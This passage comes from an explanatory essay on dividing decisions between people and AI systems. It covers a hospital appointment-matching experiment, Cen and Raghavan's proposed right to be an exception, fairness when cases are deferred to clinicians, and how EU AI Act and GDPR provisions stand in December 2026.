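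One remedy is to send people some of the common cases as well. Sending them a random 5% would lower accuracy from 92.2% to 91.8%, a small loss if it preserves most of their skill. It would also show whether the system is still better on those cases. If the hospital uses the system's answer and the doctor reads the case only for practice, the patients lose nothing, but the hospital still has to pay for her time.

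The institution should measure this skill instead of asking people whether they still have it. Pesenti and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt more capable when a system chose their cases than when they got random ones. They also cite a warning that such systems leave people with the hardest cases and no help with them.

### When the best people should keep all the work

The best rule can differ between people doing the same job. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2025), 800 people assigned patients to appointments at an imaginary hospital. Each task had 20 patients and ten time slots with two places each, and the aim was to have as many patients as possible turn up. An algorithm first placed the patients it was most confident about. A participant then had two minutes to place the rest, using a grid in which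 darker green meant a better chance of attending. The researchers varied the number left to the participant from 5 to 20.

The algorithm was not better on average in this experiment. To imitate people with private information, the researchers gave the participants accurate chances of attendance and the algorithm inaccurate ones. They then sorted participants by how well they had done and looked for the best way to divide the work in each group:

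| Participants | Best number of patients to leave to the person | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top 40% | 20 | People alone beat both the algorithm and the combination |
| Middle 20% | 15 | The combination beat both people alone and the algorithm |
| Bottom 40% | 18 | No number was reliably better than people alone |
| Everyone | 18 | The combination beat both people alone and the algorithm |

If a hospital left each person 18 patients, it would get the best average result possible from a single rule, but the top 40% would do worse than they could. The middle group probably gained from sharing partly because, under the time limit, they had eight seconds per patient with 15 patients and only six with 20.

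The top group's advantage may be overestimated because Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues ranked people on the same tasks they used to compare the divisions of work, a mistake that Yu and colleagues warn about in studies of radiologists. Luck would matter most in the tasks where participants placed the most patients.

The researchers looked for the best number with a procedure that tries each option, keeps a running average of the results, and favours options that have done well or that it has rarely tried. They ran it for 1,000 rounds for each group, drawing repeatedly on the recorded tasks. A full-time scheduler could do 1,000 two-minute tasks in about a week, so a hospital might find the best number for that scheduler. The hospital would need more than 1,000 rounds, because the experiment scored each placement by the patient's known chance of attending, while a hospital sees only whether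 the patient turns up. A judge would need nearly six years to hear 1,000 cases at the pace of the judges in the bail study.

### A right to be an exception

Under the rules described so far, the institution decides who counts as an exception. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, argue that the person affected should have a legal right to be considered as a possible exception. Under their proposal, an institution may not presume that a rule suits a person merely because it is accurate on average. Before it makes a harmful decision based on the rule, it must take enough care to establish that the person is not an exception, and it must take more care when the possible harm is greater.

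The institution has to consider how much harm the decision could do, how individualized the rule is, and how much uncertainty remains, including uncertainty that no extra information could remove. A rule is more individualized when it uses more of the relevant information about the person. Cen and Raghavan imagine locking up a newborn for life because a model predicts the child will commit murder. Even a model that used everything anyone could know at birth would leave far too much uncertainty to justify this.

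A person can therefore have a valid complaint even if the decision was correct. If a court sentenced people by tossing a coin, some of the sentences would be right, but the court would still wrong everyone it sentenced. This matters for defendants in jail, who can't prove that they would have stayed out of trouble. A rule can also be wrong about someone without violating the right, if the institution took enough care.

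US courts already recognise something similar for the most severe punishments. In 1976 the Supreme Court rejected automatic death sentences because a court must consider the individual offender and the circumstances of the offence. But Wisconsin's Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from Eric Loomis, whom a lower court had sentenced to six years in prison after consulting a secret risk algorithm. It relied partly on the algorithm's accuracy and on Loomis's opportunity to check the information about himself. Cen and Raghavan object that accuracy is an average, so it doesn't show that the algorithm suited Loomis.

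They also argue that being an exception to an algorithm can be worse than being misjudged by a person, because many institutions may use the same algorithm. Suppose each of ten employers has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in ten million. If they all use the same software, that chance is 20%.

Someone who thinks an institution has violated the right could challenge it in three stages, modelled on US employment discrimination law:

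1. The subject shows that the institution failed to consider harm, individualization or uncertainty properly.
2. The institution can reply that doing better would have cost too much or harmed others disproportionately.
3. The subject can still win by describing a better procedure without those drawbacks.

One worry is that everyone who dislikes a decision will claim to be an exception. Cen and Raghavan answer that the subject must first find a fault in how the institution made the decision. This requirement protects institutions that follow the right steps, but many would probably find it simpler to offer a human review to anyone who asks. Suppose 50 people in 1,000 are real exceptions, and reviewers grant 80% of their requests but also 10% of everyone else's. If 40 real exceptions and 190 others apply, reviewers grant 32 requests correctly and 19 wrongly. If all 1,000 apply, they grant 40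 correctly and 95 wrongly.

Access is likely to be unequal, because a challenge takes time, confidence and often a lawyer. If 80% of the people who would do better without the system bring a challenge when they have a lawyer, and 20% do when they don't, those with lawyers are four times as likely to benefit, even if reviewers treat all applicants alike. The proposal's requirement that institutions justify a decision before making it helps because it protects people who would never complain.

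Delay is harder to deal with. A bail decision takes minutes, but a three-stage challenge could easily last longer than the criminal case. A court could release the defendant while it considers the challenge, but then every detained defendant would have a reason to bring one.

Cen and Raghavan say little about how well anyone else would decide. If the uncertainty is too great, they want the institution to choose the less harmful option. That makes sense for bail if we count only harm to the defendant, although release can harm other people. It gives no answer for the heart patient, who could have a stroke without the drug or a dangerous bleed with it. Doubt about a score also doesn't show that a human should decide instead, because the human may be even less reliable. A court could respect the right by detaining people only at a higher level of predicted risk, without giving judges more freedom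 to override the score.

### Groups the system serves worse

It seems natural to send the groups that a system serves worse to humans, but this helps only if humans do better. Suppose an audit finds the following:

| Group | System's accuracy | Humans' accuracy | Effect of sending the group to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 88% | −6 points |
| B | 82% | 87% | +5 points |
| C | 82% | 76% | −6 points |

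A test of the system alone would show that it serves B and C equally badly. Sending both to humans would help B and make C worse off. Group C might be women whose heart attacks doctors tend to mistake for anxiety, a bias the system has only partly learned. In the bail study, release rates fell much more for non-white defendants than for white ones after a shocking case, so sending defendants to a judge can expose them to a bias that a score doesn't have.

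An institution needs results for both humans and the system in each group, and these are hard to collect for small groups. By the formula above, showing that a system's accuracy in one group is 5 points below a benchmark of 90% takes about 280 cases. If the group makes up 1% of patients, a hospital has to see about 28,000 patients to find that many. If the doctors might be biased, the correct answers must also come from another source, such as a biopsy or the later course of the illness.

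A system that learns to defer can send doctors a disproportionate share of rare conditions, as the chest X-ray tests showed, and it could do the same with patients from groups that are rare in the training data. When Pesenti and colleagues removed most examples of one category of tweet from a system's training data, that category's share of the cases handed to humans rose from about 47% to 92%. Patients handed over this way would wait longer for an answer, and their outcomes would depend on the doctors' biases.

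Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026), in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, propose a group-aware system for dividing work between models and clinicians. It trains a separate model for each group, such as each sex or age band. For each new image, another model sets how much weight each group's model and the clinician receive, and a final step combines their answers. Unlike an earlier method, the system needs to know patients' groups only for training and for checking the results, not for each new case, so hospitals that don't record groups can still use it. Zhang and colleagues report that it balances accuracy, equality across groups and clinicians' workload better than methods that handle fairness and the division of work separately.

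Equality between groups is a poor target on its own. In the table, lowering A's accuracy from 94% to 82% would make the system equally accurate for every group but help nobody. Zhang and colleagues note that some methods for protecting the worst-served group reduce overall performance. The choice for a patient in group B or C should depend on which available option would serve her best, regardless of how accurate the system is for other groups.

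### What EU law requires in December 2026

The EU has detailed rules on all this, but most of the ones that would help exceptions have not yet started to apply:

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Limits on decisions made solely by automated means (data-protection law) | In force |
| Permission to use sensitive data to look for bias (AI Act) | In force, but doesn't oblige anyone to look |
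| Human oversight and information about groups, for listed uses such as hiring and the courts (AI Act) | Starts on 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in medical devices (AI Act) | Starts on 2 August 2028 |

The current text of the AI Act's rule on human oversight, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires makers of systems the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that overseers can disregard, override or reverse an output "in any particular situation". Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. This rules out full automation with nobody able to step in. But the power to override belongs to the people "to whom human oversight is assigned", which seems to leave a hospital free to assign it only to doctors with a proven record. The article doesn't require anyone to show that overrides improve results.

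The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, set the later starting dates. Lawmakers postponed the duties partly because technical standards were late. Only one standard had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Systems already on the market when the duties begin will have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private clinic could therefore keep using an older system for years without meeting the new requirements.

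Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that another law authorises. Where the exception rests on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to step in and contest the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily, so having a human merely sign off on the score may not take the decision outside Article 22.

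That law may change. The Council of the EU announced in October that member states had agreed a negotiating position on simplifying data-protection rules (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reported that negotiations over the final text would follow (*EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Until they produce a new law, Article 22 stays as it is.

For medical devices, the most relevant new duty is for the maker to tell the hospital, "when appropriate", how a high-risk system performs for specific groups. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires this information in the system's instructions. It also requires training and test data that sufficiently represent the people on whom the system will be used. The device industry had asked to meet the AI requirements through its own sector's rules alone,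 but MedTech Europe acknowledges in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that the industry did not get this. The Commission still has until August 2027 to specify which AI Act duties it will relax for products whose own rules protect people equally well.

Until August 2028, hospitals in the EU have to rely mainly on existing device law, which requires makers to state which patients a device is for but doesn't expressly require separate accuracy figures for each group. A hospital that wants such figures can produce its own. A new article, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets the hospital process sensitive data such as ethnicity if this is strictly necessary to detect or correct harmful bias and no other data would do. The hospital must restrict access to the data and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

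None of these rules depends on whether the human or the system would do better. Someone who faces a fully automated decision can often ask for a human, even if the human is less accurate. But patients in group C, who do better with the system than with doctors, have no similar right to ask for the system.
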